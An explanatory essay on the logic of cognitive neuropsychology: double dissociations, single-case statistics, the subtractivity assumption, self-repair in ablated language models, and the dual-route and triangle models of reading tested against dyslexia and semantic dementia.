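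Some systems with no separate components can still dissociate. Shallice's example, again in Davies, is a pair of patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees normally at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. The cells that respond to these two places belong to one continuous map, so it would be odd to call each patch a module. Ganis reports in *Can double dissociation uncover the modularity of cognitive processes?* that even fully distributed systems can produce double dissociations. Researchers have since tested this possibility by damaging simulated networks.

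Shallice thought Fodor's idea of a module was too strict for neuropsychology. According to Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, he preferred the weaker idea that two systems differ in function if one can work without the other, though perhaps less efficiently. The cases of H.M. and K.F. support this idea better than they support a complete separation between two memory stores.

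### The charge of circularity

In 2001 Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone raised a more fundamental objection, that searching for dissociations already assumes the mind has modules. Patients rarely have a single, isolated deficit, so a researcher has to decide which patients are "pure" cases, and that decision depends on a theory about what the modules are. As supporters of rival theories reject each other's cases and look for purer ones, the list of reasons for excluding patients grows, and so does the number of modules. Van Orden and his colleagues argued from a well-known double dissociation in reading, and concluded that the method never settles on a fixed set of pure cases or modules.

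The memory patients illustrate the objection. K.F. was not a pure case. He spoke haltingly, read slowly and spelled at the level of a six-year-old, so Warrington and Shallice had to argue that none of this explained his short memory span. Psychologists have also divided memory further, as the objection predicts. K.F.'s case suggested separate short-term stores for things heard and things seen, and H.M.'s suggested a difference between learning facts and learning skills. Ramminger and colleagues add that when a patient has only partly lost an ability, a supporter of modules can dismiss the case as impure, while an opponent can treat it as evidence against modules.

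But circular reasoning should produce the results researchers expect, and K.F.'s results surprised one of the researchers who reported them. The model he contradicted also had separate stores, so a general belief in separate components could not have led anyone to expect the particular arrangement his results suggested. The charge of circularity is stronger when researchers exclude patients only after seeing that their scores do not fit. They can reduce this risk by setting the selection criteria in advance and reporting the patients who fail them.

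If people learn skills and facts in different ways, a good theory of memory should separate them. But we cannot tell from dissociations alone when to stop dividing memory more finely, because two tasks that differ in any component could dissociate in some patient.

### Inference to the best explanation

Lawrence Weiskrantz, an early commentator on Teuber, accepted in 1968 that a double dissociation does not logically prove anything about separate functions. In 1989 he called it "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". Davies develops this view, arguing that cognitive neuropsychologists reason from double dissociations by inference to the best explanation, as other scientists do, and have no special rule for inferring separate modules. They compare the available theories by how probable each is given all the evidence and by how much each explains.

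Davies notes that critics have published papers called *What do double dissociations prove?* and *Why double dissociations don't mean much*, but nobody has published one called "Reaction times don't mean much". Psychologists use reaction times to choose between theories even though they know that reaction times can have several causes. On this view, a counterexample like Chater's shows that an alternative explanation is possible. To weaken the case for separate components in a particular study, a critic must also show that the alternative is a plausible account of the patients in that study.

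Davies is right about the logic, but some researchers had encouraged the stricter interpretation. Teuber wrote of "conclusive proof", and Shallice complained in 1988 that his colleagues had begun to treat explanations based on separate systems as almost a matter of logic. The best explanation is also only the best that researchers have thought of so far, so a double dissociation that seemed to require two modules can become weaker evidence for them when someone describes a single system that would fail in the same way.

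Chater agrees that patients can provide strong evidence, and that even a single dissociation can do so if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it. K.F. is a good example. His scores are much better evidence against the old model of memory than for any particular replacement. Two entirely separate stores would explain them, but so would overlapping stores or several routes to learning.

### Establishing a dissociation in one patient

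All these arguments start from the claim that a patient is impaired on one task and not on another. With a single patient, this claim needs a suitable statistical test. Researchers have often converted the patient's score to a z score, the number of standard deviations between it and a healthy control group's average, and then looked up how rare such a score would be in a normal distribution. This treats the control group's average and standard deviation as if they were those of the whole population. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, call the practice inappropriate when the control group is of modest size, as most are.

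John Crawford and David Howell had published a better test in 1998:

t = (x − M) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

Here x is the patient's score, M and s are the mean and standard deviation of the controls, and n is the number of controls. The researcher compares t with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. On the word-pair test, K.F. scored 14.5, and the 50 controls of Warrington and Shallice had a mean of 15.72 and a standard deviation of 2.81:

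t = (14.5 − 15.72) / (2.81 × √(51 / 50)) = −0.43

About a third of healthy people would score lower than this, so there is no sign of an impairment. With 50 controls, the z score is almost the same as the t score, but with five the difference matters. A patient who scores two standard deviations below the mean of five controls has a z score of −2, which gives a one-tailed probability of 0.023. The t score is −1.83, with a probability of 0.071, so the apparent deficit is not significant at the usual level of 0.05.

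The size of the control group affects both false alarms and missed deficits. If scores follow a normal distribution and the researcher tests for a deficit at the 5 per cent level, the figures are:

| Number of controls | Healthy people whom a z score wrongly classes as impaired | Standard deviations below the control mean needed for a significant t | Chance that t detects a patient two standard deviations below the population mean |
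|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.4% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 1.92 | 60% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 1.69 | 92% |

The t test keeps the false alarm rate at 5 per cent for every group size, but it cannot make up for the lack of information in a small group.

A dissociation also requires a test of the difference between the tasks. Suppose that ten controls take two tests, and that a patient is 2.4 standard deviations below their average on one and 0.9 below it on the other. The Crawford-Howell test finds a deficit on the first test (p = 0.02) and none on the second (p = 0.21). It is tempting to call this a dissociation, but the two scores might not differ reliably from each other. Crawford, Howell and Paul Garthwaite provided a test for this in 1998:

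t = (z₁ − z₂) / √((2 − 2r) × (n + 1) / n)

The two z scores come from the two tests, and r is the correlation between the tests among the controls. If r is 0.5, t is −1.43 and the two-tailed probability is 0.19, so the patient does not meet the criteria for a dissociation. If r is 0.9, healthy people rarely do much better on one test than on the other, and the same scores give a t of −3.20 and a probability of 0.01. The formula is only approximate because the standard deviations in the z scores are estimates, and a revised test from 2005 improves on it.

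Crawford and colleagues proposed that a dissociation should require a significant difference between the patient's scores on the two tasks as well as a deficit. They simulated healthy people taking the tests and found that these criteria seldom misclassified a healthy person as having a dissociation. That low error rate applies to one planned comparison. A researcher who gives a patient ten tests can compare 45 pairs of scores, and at the 5 per cent level about two of those differences would be significant by chance.

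Low power is a particular problem for the task that the patient is supposed to have kept, because a small control group can make an impaired ability look spared. With five controls, a patient whose score is two standard deviations below the population average has a 57 per cent chance of passing as unimpaired. K.F.'s 50 controls make this less likely, but his score would have counted as a deficit only below about 11. He could have lost several points because of the accident and still have had a normal score.

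## What must hold for a damaged system to reveal the intact one

K.F.'s scores are evidence about healthy memory only if his memory, apart from the damage, was the same system that healthy people have. Caramazza set out what such inferences require in two papers, *The logic of neuropsychological research and the problem of patient classification* (1984) and *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986). In his account, a researcher explains a patient's performance with a model of the normal system plus a hypothesised lesion, which is a change to one or more of the model's components. For G.R., who read "daughter" as "sister", the model might have one path from print to meaning and another from print to sound. The hypothesised lesion would destroy the path to sound and leave the path through meaning imprecise. G.R.'s errors support this model if the damaged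 version would produce them and rival models would not, under any plausible damage.

Researchers cannot observe such a lesion directly. A scan shows where tissue has died, but not which components of the model depended on it. Researchers therefore infer the lesion from the same errors that are supposed to test the model. If they could propose any lesion, they could make almost any model fit those errors.

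### Subtractivity and universality

The subtractivity assumption, which Caramazza called transparency, is that damage may remove or weaken components of the normal system but does not add any or reorganise the rest. This limits the lesions a researcher may propose. In Coltheart's version, damage can impair or delete the boxes and arrows of a diagram but "cannot introduce new ones".

The universality assumption is that all healthy people share the same cognitive architecture for the ability studied. A person whose language depends on the right side of the brain instead of the left does not violate the assumption if the processing steps are the same. The argument from H.M. and K.F. needs this assumption because it combines evidence from two people. If K.F. had always learned word lists differently from other people, comparing him with H.M. would mean comparing two different systems.

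Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, point out that brain imaging studies also rely on universality when they average healthy people. Subtractivity is the assumption that only the study of damage needs. Critics have often rejected it because the brain reorganises after an injury, but Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that a change in the brain need not be a change in the cognitive architecture. They imagine a stroke that destroys one of three brain regions. Suppose that region X recognises written words, region Y lies next to it, and region Z, in the matching place on the other side of the brain, recognises faces:

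| After the loss of X | Does subtractivity hold? | What a researcher might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Y and Z work as before | yes | – |
| Y or Z takes over word recognition at no cost | yes | word recognition does not depend on X in healthy people |
| Z takes over word recognition and becomes worse at recognising faces | yes | X normally helps to recognise faces |
| Y or Z processes print in a way that no healthy brain does | no | healthy people read in this way |

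Only the last case clearly breaks the assumption. The patient's errors would come from a component that healthy people do not have, so a model of normal reading that explained them would be wrong.

Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut reported in 2014 that patients with left-hemisphere damage had severe reading problems and slight problems with faces, while patients with right-hemisphere damage had the reverse. They concluded that both hemispheres contribute to both abilities. Fischer-Baum and Campana suggest that each hemisphere might normally have one job and take on some of the other's after an injury, at the expense of its own. They consider this a problem only for claims about location. But a researcher who saw a patient with both impairments might also infer that reading and face recognition share a component, which is a claim about architecture. Inferences from associations, already weaker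 than inferences from dissociations, can therefore be wrong even if subtractivity holds.

### Single patients and groups

Caramazza concluded that researchers should study patients one at a time. If universality holds, averaging healthy people is reasonable, because they all have the same system. Patients have different lesions, so an average may describe nobody. In this invented example, two people with the same diagnosis take two tests of grammar:

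| | Speaking | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 20% | 95% |
| Patient 2 | 95% | 20% |
| Average | 57.5% | 57.5% |

If two patients form a double dissociation, averaging their scores can make it look as if they have moderate damage to one system that serves both tasks. To justify averaging, a researcher would have to show that both patients have the same functional lesion. That requires testing each patient thoroughly, and the individual results would then already provide the evidence. Choosing patients by syndrome does not solve the problem, because the symptoms of a syndrome such as Broca's aphasia may occur together only because the damaged brain areas share a blood supply.

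There are good reasons to study many patients, but not to average their results. Defenders of group studies can point out that a single patient may have been unusual before the injury, which later tests cannot easily reveal. Finding the same pattern in several people makes this less likely to be the explanation. Researchers who want to locate a function in the brain also need many patients with different lesions. When Schwartz, Dell and colleagues studied naming in 94 people, they fitted their model to each person separately, an approach known as a case series.

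A group average can still refute a theory that implies a limit on every patient's performance. If a theory implies that nobody with a particular injury can repeat nonwords, an average of 30 per cent correct counts against it, no matter which patients answered correctly.

### What patients' scores can identify

Even if both assumptions hold, different architectures may fail in the same ways. Glymour (1994) analysed this problem formally in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* and argued that, with some idealisation, whether an experimental design can uncover an architecture depends on what investigators are willing to assume beforehand.

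A small example illustrates the point. Suppose that a patient either can or cannot do each of two tasks, and that a task fails if any component it needs is damaged. Three architectures then allow these patterns:

| Architecture | If each patient has one damaged component | If a patient may have several |
|---|---|---|
| Separate: one component for task I, another for task II | I lost; II lost | I lost; II lost; both lost |
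| Partly shared: one component for each task and a third for both | I lost; II lost; both lost | I lost; II lost; both lost |
| Nested: one component for both tasks and another for task II only | II lost; both lost | II lost; both lost |

A patient who has lost only task I rules out the nested architecture. A patient who has lost both tasks rules out separate components, but only if we assume damage affects one component at a time. Without that assumption, no number of patients could distinguish the separate architecture from the partly shared one, yet strokes often affect several components. To accept the nested architecture, the researcher must also assume that the missing pattern would have been observed by now if it were possible.

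The table depends on subtractivity, the assumption that damage does not create new components. If it could, a patient with a nested architecture might lose task I and recover task II by a new method, and this pattern would no longer rule out any architecture.

### Old components in new roles

K.F. may have learned word lists by using intact components in a new way, which subtractivity allows. Letter-by-letter reading is a clearer example. After damage towards the back of the left side of the brain, some people can no longer recognise written words at a glance but can still identify letters. They name the letters, often under their breath, and work out the word from its spelling. Healthy adults read a seven-letter word almost as fast as a three-letter one, but these patients need more time for each extra letter, from a fraction of a second in mild cases to several seconds in severe ones.

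Healthy people can also name letters and recognise a word that someone spells aloud, so the patient has no new component. But the patient's reading times don't show that healthy readers identify letters one after another. Subtractivity implies only that the patient's components are normal, and healthy people may not use them for the same task.

Deep dyslexia, in which patients like G.R. misread words as others with related meanings, raises the same problem. Coltheart has argued since 1980 that these patients read with the right hemisphere, which has a limited reading ability of its own. In 1989 Karalyn Patterson and two colleagues described a teenager who had lost her left hemisphere to surgery and whose remaining reading resembled deep dyslexia. Her case shows that a right hemisphere alone can produce something like the disorder, but not that it does so in most patients. In 1998 Cathy Price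 and colleagues scanned two people with deep dyslexia as they read and found activity in undamaged parts of the left hemisphere, which suggests that the right hemisphere was not working alone.

If Coltheart is right, G.R.'s errors still show that a direct path from print to meaning exists, but not that healthy readers rely on it, because the left hemisphere might normally read differently.

It can be hard to tell whether a patient is using a normal route or a strategy acquired since the injury. People with optic aphasia cannot name objects they see, but can often show with a gesture how to use them. Humphreys, Heinke and Yoon, in *Cognitive Neuropsychology and Computational Modelling*, describe one such patient who, when shown three objects, was bad at choosing the two that are used together, such as a hammer and a nail. He chose perfectly when he heard the objects' names instead. He had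 the knowledge but could not reach it properly from sight, so his good gestures need another explanation. People might have a direct route from an object's appearance to an action, or patients might work out an object's use from its shape and whatever they still know about it.

In 1998, Rumiati and Humphreys tested for the direct route in healthy people by having them gesture under time pressure. Participants tended to make errors based on appearance when they saw the objects, such as a writing gesture for a knife, and made more errors of meaning when they read the names. Healthy people in a hurry are unlikely to be reasoning about an object's use, so the direct route probably exists, though patients might still add a strategy of their own.

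### Effects on undamaged regions

Diaschisis is a loss of function in an undamaged region caused by damage to a connected region. Parr, Rees and Friston (2018), in *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, give it as a reason mapping symptoms onto lesions can mislead. Distant regions can also become more active, according to Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*.

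In 2006 Dorothee Saur and colleagues scanned 14 people with aphasia on average 2 days, 12 days and 321 days after a stroke. At first there was little activity even in the undamaged language areas of the left hemisphere. Activity then rose on both sides, especially the right, and later shifted back to the left as language improved. A patient's functional lesion in the first days may therefore be much larger than the dead tissue, and a dissociation observed then may not last. The damage would then have weakened more components than a scan of the tissue suggests, which is compatible with subtractivity.

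Some distant effects make it harder to interpret what patients can still do. Humphreys and colleagues describe a network, the Naming and Action Model, that can select an action either from knowledge of what an object is or directly from its appearance. When the researchers damaged the direct route, that route sent noise to the units that select actions. The network then selected wrong actions when the input was an object, even though the route through meaning was intact and still produced the right action when the input was the object's name. People with visual apraxia can likewise recognise an object, and can show its use when they hear its name but not when they see it.

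A diagram of two independent routes does not predict this failure, because the intact route should be enough. The network gained no new component, but its damaged route did more harm than losing that route entirely would have done. The simulation shows only that this mechanism could cause visual apraxia.

A second lesion can improve performance. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* describes a person who ignored the left side of space after damage to the right parietal lobe, until another lesion, in the left frontal lobe, reversed this. One explanation is that the second lesion removed connections that had been inhibiting regions the person needed. Such cases are rare, but they are exceptions to the assumption behind Shallice's cross-over test that losing more of a system never improves performance.

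### Recovery and patient J.B.

After a stroke that impairs language, people often show more activity than healthy controls in the tissue around the damage and in matching areas of the right hemisphere. Fischer-Baum and Campana list several possible reasons. The lost function may have moved, the patient may rely more on an existing route, or the extra activity may be interfering with language. In one study, magnetic stimulation that disrupted right-sided activity improved patients' speech. But when a second stroke damages these areas, people often lose the language they had regained, so the activity must have been useful in at least some patients.

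In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) review many of the classic studies of patients and animals and doubt that spared tissue takes on new roles at all. They think injury probably strengthens abilities the tissue already had. This would favour subtractivity, at least in adults, though children may differ. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* mentions a man who had above-average language at 26, although surgeons had removed his left hemisphere when he was five. His right hemisphere may have developed abilities it would not otherwise have had.

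Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues looked for reorganisation in J.B., a secretary with the same kind of memory impairment as K.F. (*Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, 2017). In 1959, when she was 24, surgeons removed a tumour from the left side of her brain. She was severely aphasic at first and recovered well, but her memory span never returned to normal. She could repeat only 3.4 digits or 2.5 words on average, but her long-term memory for words was normal.

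Psychologists often divide verbal short-term memory into a store for speech sounds and a process of silent rehearsal. J.B. seemed to have lost the store and kept the rehearsal. If so, rehearsal should still activate its usual areas, chiefly Broca's area at the front of the left hemisphere. The researchers measured blood flow in her brain twelve times. In six scans, she watched letters appear and picked out those that rhyme with "B", and in the other six, she compared unfamiliar shapes. She scored 77 per cent on rhymes, rising to 90 per cent in the last two blocks, while healthy people scored 98 per cent.

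The rhyming task activated Broca's area most strongly, as in healthy people, and the damaged region, where earlier studies had placed the store, showed no activity. Paulesu and colleagues concluded that the results supported "cognitive subtraction", at least in this case.

J.B. also showed activity in the matching areas on the right, although it was weaker (a z score of 3.1 opposite Broca's area, against 4.9 in the area itself). This need not mean that her brain had reorganised after the injury. After her death, the researchers gave the same task to 14 healthy people with an average age of 60, and seven of them activated the right-sided match of Broca's area and six the match of the damaged region. The comparison is inexact because the later study used a different scanning method and a more lenient threshold for individuals. Only three of the six activations opposite the damaged region met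 the threshold of p = 0.001 applied to J.B.

The scans are good evidence that rehearsal had not moved to a new place, but weaker evidence that it worked as before, because a region can be active in the same task and process information differently. The result also applies only to rehearsal. The largest part of J.B.'s lesion, 37 per cent, lay in the middle temporal gyrus, an area associated with words and their meanings, yet her language had largely recovered. Other regions must have supported it, though they may already have done so before her operation.

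### Self-repair in language models

When researchers ablate part of a trained language model, every other weight stays the same and the model does not learn afterwards, so subtractivity holds by construction. Ablation can still mislead researchers about what a component does, because removing it changes the input to later layers.

In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind ablated attention layers in a model as it recalled facts, and found that a later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off units at random during training and might have made it robust to missing parts. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found similar self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly from one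 text to another and sometimes overcorrected. One cause was that the model rescales its total activity before producing an answer, so removing one contribution makes the others count for more.

Suppose that a head adds 2.0 points to the model's score for the correct word. When researchers ablate the head, the score falls by only 0.8, because the contribution of later layers rises by 1.2. Two different mechanisms would give this result:

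| | Head | Later layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Counterweight, intact model | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Counterweight, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layers act as a backup, they compensate only when the head is missing, so the fall in the score alone would greatly underestimate the head's contribution. If they act as a counterweight, they always cancel part of the head's signal and stop when it is removed. The fall of 0.8 then correctly measures the head's overall effect, although it hides the head's direct contribution of 2.0. Ablating only the later layers would distinguish the two cases, because the score would stay the same with a backup and rise by 1.2 with a counterweight.

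Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair comes from counterweights. They changed a signal by different amounts instead of only removing it, and described the response of each later unit r with a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ

Here λ is the dose, own_r is a constant and γ_r is the slope. If λ stands for the strength of the head's signal, the counterweight in the table has a constant of 0 and a slope of −0.6, so it contributes −1.2 when the signal is 2.0 and nothing when the signal is absent. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would bend the line. In four models judging factual claims, 68 of the 81 later components examined fitted the straight line. This strongly supports counterweights in that task, but 13 components did not fit, and other tasks may involve other mechanisms.

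*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of change in one model, Pythia-410M. The study removed ten retrieval heads one at a time. These heads bring in relevant information from earlier in the text. Other heads normally lower the score of a word that the model is about to copy. This suppression fell almost to zero as more retrieval heads were removed, as expected if it offsets their contribution. Meanwhile, a set of backup heads contributed more. They did not respond this way when the study blocked only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads, so their response must depend on a less direct effect of the damage. The study also measured repair in OPT and Llama models, but it did not remove equal contributions from each model, so the amounts of repair are not directly comparable.

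Ablation may cause only a small loss even without any repair. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads that seemed to help models distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. In Pythia-410M, ablating them had a very small effect on average and none in the best-performing layer. The study attributes this to several heads doing overlapping work, so that the others were already providing the information before the ablation. If so, removing the overlapping heads together should cause a much larger loss than removing any one of them.

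## Reading disorders and two rival models of reading aloud

According to Davies, psychologists have developed computer models of normal and impaired performance further for reading aloud than for any other ability. English suits this work because its spelling is only partly predictable. "Mint" follows the usual pattern, but "pint" is an exception word, because its *i* is long while the *i* in "mint", "hint" and "tint" is short. "Slint" is a nonword, a made-up string of letters that people can pronounce without having seen it before.

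Brain damage can affect exceptions and nonwords separately. People with surface dyslexia read regular words and nonwords well but tend to regularise exceptions, so they pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". People with phonological dyslexia read familiar words, including exceptions, but have trouble with nonwords. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives the scores of one clear case of each, which McCarthy and Warrington reported in 1986 and Funnell in 1983:

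| Patient | Disorder | Real words | Nonwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.T. | surface dyslexia | 100% of regular words, 47% of exceptions | 100% |
| W.B. | phonological dyslexia | 90% | could not read even the simplest |

W.B.'s score of 90 per cent is for real words of all kinds. Even if all his errors were on exceptions, he read exceptions better than K.T. did, as long as they made up at least about a fifth of his list. The two patients therefore probably pass Shallice's cross-over test for resource artefacts.

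### The dual-route cascaded model

The traditional explanation is that readers have two routes from print to sound. Max Coltheart and his colleagues turned this idea into a computer program, the dual-route cascaded model (DRC), during the 1990s. Its stages cascade, as in word production, so none waits for the one before it to finish. The program reads "pint" as follows:

1. Units that detect the strokes on the page activate the letters P, I, N and T.
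2. On the lexical route, the letters activate the unit for "pint" in a store of written words. This activates the matching unit in a store of spoken words, which activates the phonemes of "pint", with a long *i*.
3. On the non-lexical route, a system of rules converts each grapheme (a letter or group of letters that stands for one phoneme) into its usual sound. The rules produce a short *i*.
4. Both routes send their activation to the same phoneme units, where the long *i* normally wins.

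"Slint" has no unit in either store, so its pronunciation has to come from the rules. With "mint", both routes give the same answer.

If damage removes "pint" from the store of written words, the program applies its rules and regularises the word, as in surface dyslexia. If damage affects the rules instead, the program still reads "pint" but fails on "slint", as in phonological dyslexia. The program can also be damaged so that it regularises every exception word but reads everything else perfectly, a pattern that no patient has shown. Coltheart replies that whether an injury can destroy one route and completely spare the other depends on how the routes are laid out in the brain, which the model does not specify. The reply is fair, but it also means that the absence of such patients cannot count against the model.

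The diagram of the DRC also has a path through word meanings. Coltheart and his colleagues have not programmed this path, because the model can read every word in its vocabulary without it.

### One network for regular words and exceptions

The case for two routes once rested on the claim that no single mechanism could pronounce both exceptions and nonwords. Mark Seidenberg and Jay McClelland challenged this claim in 1989 with a connectionist network that had no separate routes. After training on 2,897 one-syllable words, it read more than 97 per cent of them correctly. It was worse than healthy adults at nonwords, partly because of how it coded letters and sounds. In 1996 David Plaut and three colleagues, including Seidenberg and McClelland, gave a similar network one unit for each grapheme and each phoneme. It learned all 2,998 of its training words and read nonwords about as well as adults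 do.

Such a network handles "pint" and "slint" with the same connections. To show how, Bullinaria gives a partly trained network extra practice on single words and measures its error on "tint". Practice on "dint" reduces the error because both words need the same changes to the weights. Practice on "pint" increases it, and practice on "comb" makes little difference. What the network learns from one regular word therefore helps it read others, and what it learns from all of them helps it read "slint". "Pint" needs weight changes that conflict with those its neighbours need, so the network learns it later and loses it more easily.

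This explains K.T.'s reading but not W.B.'s. Single-route networks of this kind showed surface dyslexia, including the regularisation errors, when Bullinaria damaged them, but never phonological dyslexia. W.B. is therefore the more informative patient, because a damaged network would lose exceptions before it lost the regularities that nonwords depend on.

### The triangle model

Seidenberg and McClelland presented their network as one part of a larger model, known as the triangle model. It has three groups of units, for spelling, sound and meaning, each with distributed representations. Print can activate sound directly or through meaning.

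When the model reads "pint", the direct pathway partly activates both pronunciations of the *i*, the short one because of weights it learned from "mint" and "hint", and the long one because of weights it learned from "pint". The semantic pathway activates the word's meaning and, through it, the word's sounds, which makes the long *i* the more active of the two. "Slint" has no meaning, so its pronunciation comes almost entirely from the direct pathway, which produces a short *i*.

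The direct pathway could learn every exception by itself, as the 1996 network did. But training changes the weights only to the extent that the output is wrong, so if the semantic pathway already helps to produce "pint" correctly, the direct pathway learns the word less thoroughly. Plaut and his colleagues call this a division of labour. When the semantic pathway is damaged, the model regularises exceptions that the direct pathway never fully learned, particularly rare ones.

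The two models explain the disorders differently:

| | DRC | Triangle model |
|---|---|---|
| Surface dyslexia | damage to the lexical route | loss of support from meaning, sometimes with partial damage to the direct pathway |
| Phonological dyslexia | damage to the letter-sound rules | damage to the representation of speech sounds, or to the direct pathway while the semantic one still works |

Phonological dyslexia causes some difficulty for the triangle model. If the cause is damage to the representation of speech sounds, other tasks that involve sounds should also suffer, yet some patients read nonwords poorly and do well on those tasks. Another explanation is that these patients read familiar words through meaning. But Humphreys and colleagues point out that some patients with phonological dyslexia, apparently including W.B., had a poor understanding of the exception words they could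 read aloud. Defenders of the triangle model would have to assume that a weakened direct pathway and a vague meaning are together enough to read these words, though neither would be enough alone.

K.T. and W.B. are good evidence against a single pathway from print to sound, but they do not show which of these two models is right. In the DRC, exceptions and nonwords each depend on a route that does not help in reading the other, whereas in the triangle model the direct pathway contributes to reading both. A psychologist who inferred separate modules for exceptions and nonwords from the double dissociation would be assuming that the DRC is correct.

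### Reading in semantic dementia

The models differ on what should happen to reading aloud when people lose their knowledge of word meanings. In the DRC, reading aloud can remain intact, whereas the triangle model predicts surface dyslexia that worsens as more of this knowledge is lost.

Semantic dementia provides a test. This progressive disease shrinks the front of the temporal lobes and gradually destroys knowledge of words and objects, while speech sounds, grammar and non-verbal reasoning remain fairly normal. Patients often regularise exceptions, such as "sew" read as "sue", an example from *The neural basis of surface dyslexia in semantic dementia* (2009). Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2007), in *SD-Squared*, collected 100 sets of reading scores from 51 patients. The reading test had 168 words, with equal numbers of common and rare words and of regular words and exceptions.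 A separate score for knowledge of meaning averaged two tests that require no reading, naming pictures and matching spoken words to pictures. The table divides the 100 sets into four equal groups by this score:

| | Mild | Mild to moderate | Moderate to severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures named | 70% | 27% | 14% | 5% |
| Common regular words read | 99% | 96% | 93% | 88% |
| Rare regular words read | 94% | 89% | 81% | 73% |
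| Common exceptions read | 96% | 93% | 83% | 64% |
| Rare exceptions read | 75% | 64% | 51% | 34% |
| Nonwords read | 82% | 70% | 84% | 74% |

The score for meaning accounted for half of the variance in reading rare exception words. For every 10 points that patients lost on it, they read about 6 per cent fewer of these words. A general decline that affects difficult items most would produce some of this pattern. But the score accounted for only 2.5 per cent of the variance in reading nonwords, which are probably at least as difficult as rare regular words. This comparison is less secure than the others because researchers tested nonwords on only 34 of the 100 occasions.

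Woollams and colleagues also damaged five versions of the 1996 network, which used an outside signal in place of word meanings. The signal pushed the phoneme units towards the right answer, more strongly for common words, and its strength during training differed between versions. To simulate the disease, the researchers weakened the signal and added noise, which represented the wrong meanings that patients seem to activate when they call a goat a dog. The network's average scores accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variance in the patients' average scores for each type of word. Averages hide most of the differences between patients, so this is a less demanding test than it sounds. The noise was also necessary for the decline in reading rare regular words, which the 1996 simulation had not produced.

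Supporters of the DRC explain the association by anatomy, as in Gerstmann syndrome. The disease starts in areas that store meanings and spreads to nearby areas that the lexical route needs. To explain the errors on regular words, they have to assume that the disease eventually damages the letter-sound rules too. The triangle model has an advantage here because it predicted the association, which the DRC can only explain after the fact.

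### Patients who keep their exceptions

Three of the 51 patients, M.A., E.B. and M.G., read rare exception words normally when first tested, although their knowledge of meanings was clearly impaired. Two others, W.M. and J.P., read these words poorly while their scores on tests of meaning were still in the normal range, though harder tests already showed a semantic impairment in both.

According to the DRC, the first three patients had damaged knowledge of word meanings but an intact lexical route. Woollams and colleagues propose that healthy people differ in how much they rely on meaning when they read exceptions, and that these three had relied on it unusually little. Nobody had measured the patients' reliance on meaning before they became ill, so this explanation is easy to give after the fact. Some independent evidence supports it. Healthy people read rare exceptions better if the word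 readily brings an image to mind, and the size of this effect varies with how well they read nonwords.

The explanation also implies that these patients' normal reading of exception words should not last, since nearly everyone relies on meaning to some degree. All three patients developed surface dyslexia as their knowledge declined further. But a disease that spreads from one brain area to the next would produce the same result, so the decline is weak evidence for either model.

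E.M., a patient outside this group, is harder to explain with the triangle model. She read exceptions perfectly despite a marked loss of meaning, and she was also very accurate at lexical decision, judging whether a string of letters is a real word. Woollams and colleagues note that some of the false words in her test, such as "forkk" and "trree", had spellings that might have shown that they weren't real. That could explain her judgements, but to explain her reading they would again have to suppose that she had relied little on meaning, and they had no later tests to show whether her reading declined.

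### The dual-route reply and the argument over fit

Coltheart, Tree and Saunders (2010) responded in *Computational modeling of reading in semantic dementia* by simulating the same patients. They made 40,200 damaged versions of the DRC by deleting different proportions of its rarest words and least-used rules. For each of the 100 sets of patient scores, they chose the version that matched it best. The chosen versions reproduced the scores closely, and Coltheart and colleagues concluded that the DRC fitted the scores better than the triangle model did.

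Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2010), in *SD-Squared Revisited*, objected that anyone can match a score closely by choosing from so many versions of the model. The chosen versions also implied that some patients had partly recovered from a disease that only gets worse. Between one test and the next, damage to the lexical route fell in 10 per cent of cases and damage to the rules fell in 27 per cent. For one patient, V.H., the proportion of deleted rules had to fall from 47.5 to 20 and then to 9.5 per cent. Chance variation in test scores could explain some of these reversals, but then the simulation was fitting that variation too.

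Their own comparison of the two models is less convincing. They calculated how well each model's damage predicted its accuracy on rare exceptions. Damage accounted for 84 per cent of the variance in the triangle model and 90 per cent in the DRC, while the score for meaning accounted for 50 per cent in the patients. The triangle model is only slightly closer to the patients. They also compared the starting points of the fitted lines, which were 26.8 for the patients, 24.6 for the triangle model and 122.3 for the DRC. The first two numbers are the expected accuracy when no support from meaning remains, but the third is the expected accuracy when there is no damage. The large gap therefore doesn't show that the DRC fits badly.

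Coltheart and colleagues also put forward an equation that predicts how well a patient reads regular words:

P(regular) = P(exception) + (1 − P(exception)) × P(nonword)

A patient who reads half of the exceptions and 80 per cent of the nonwords should read 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90 per cent of the regular words. Predictions from this equation correlated at about 0.92 with the patients' scores, but they correlated about as strongly with the triangle model's scores (0.94 for common words and 0.91 for rare ones). Woollams and colleagues point out that any model with two partly independent ways of reading will approximately satisfy the equation.

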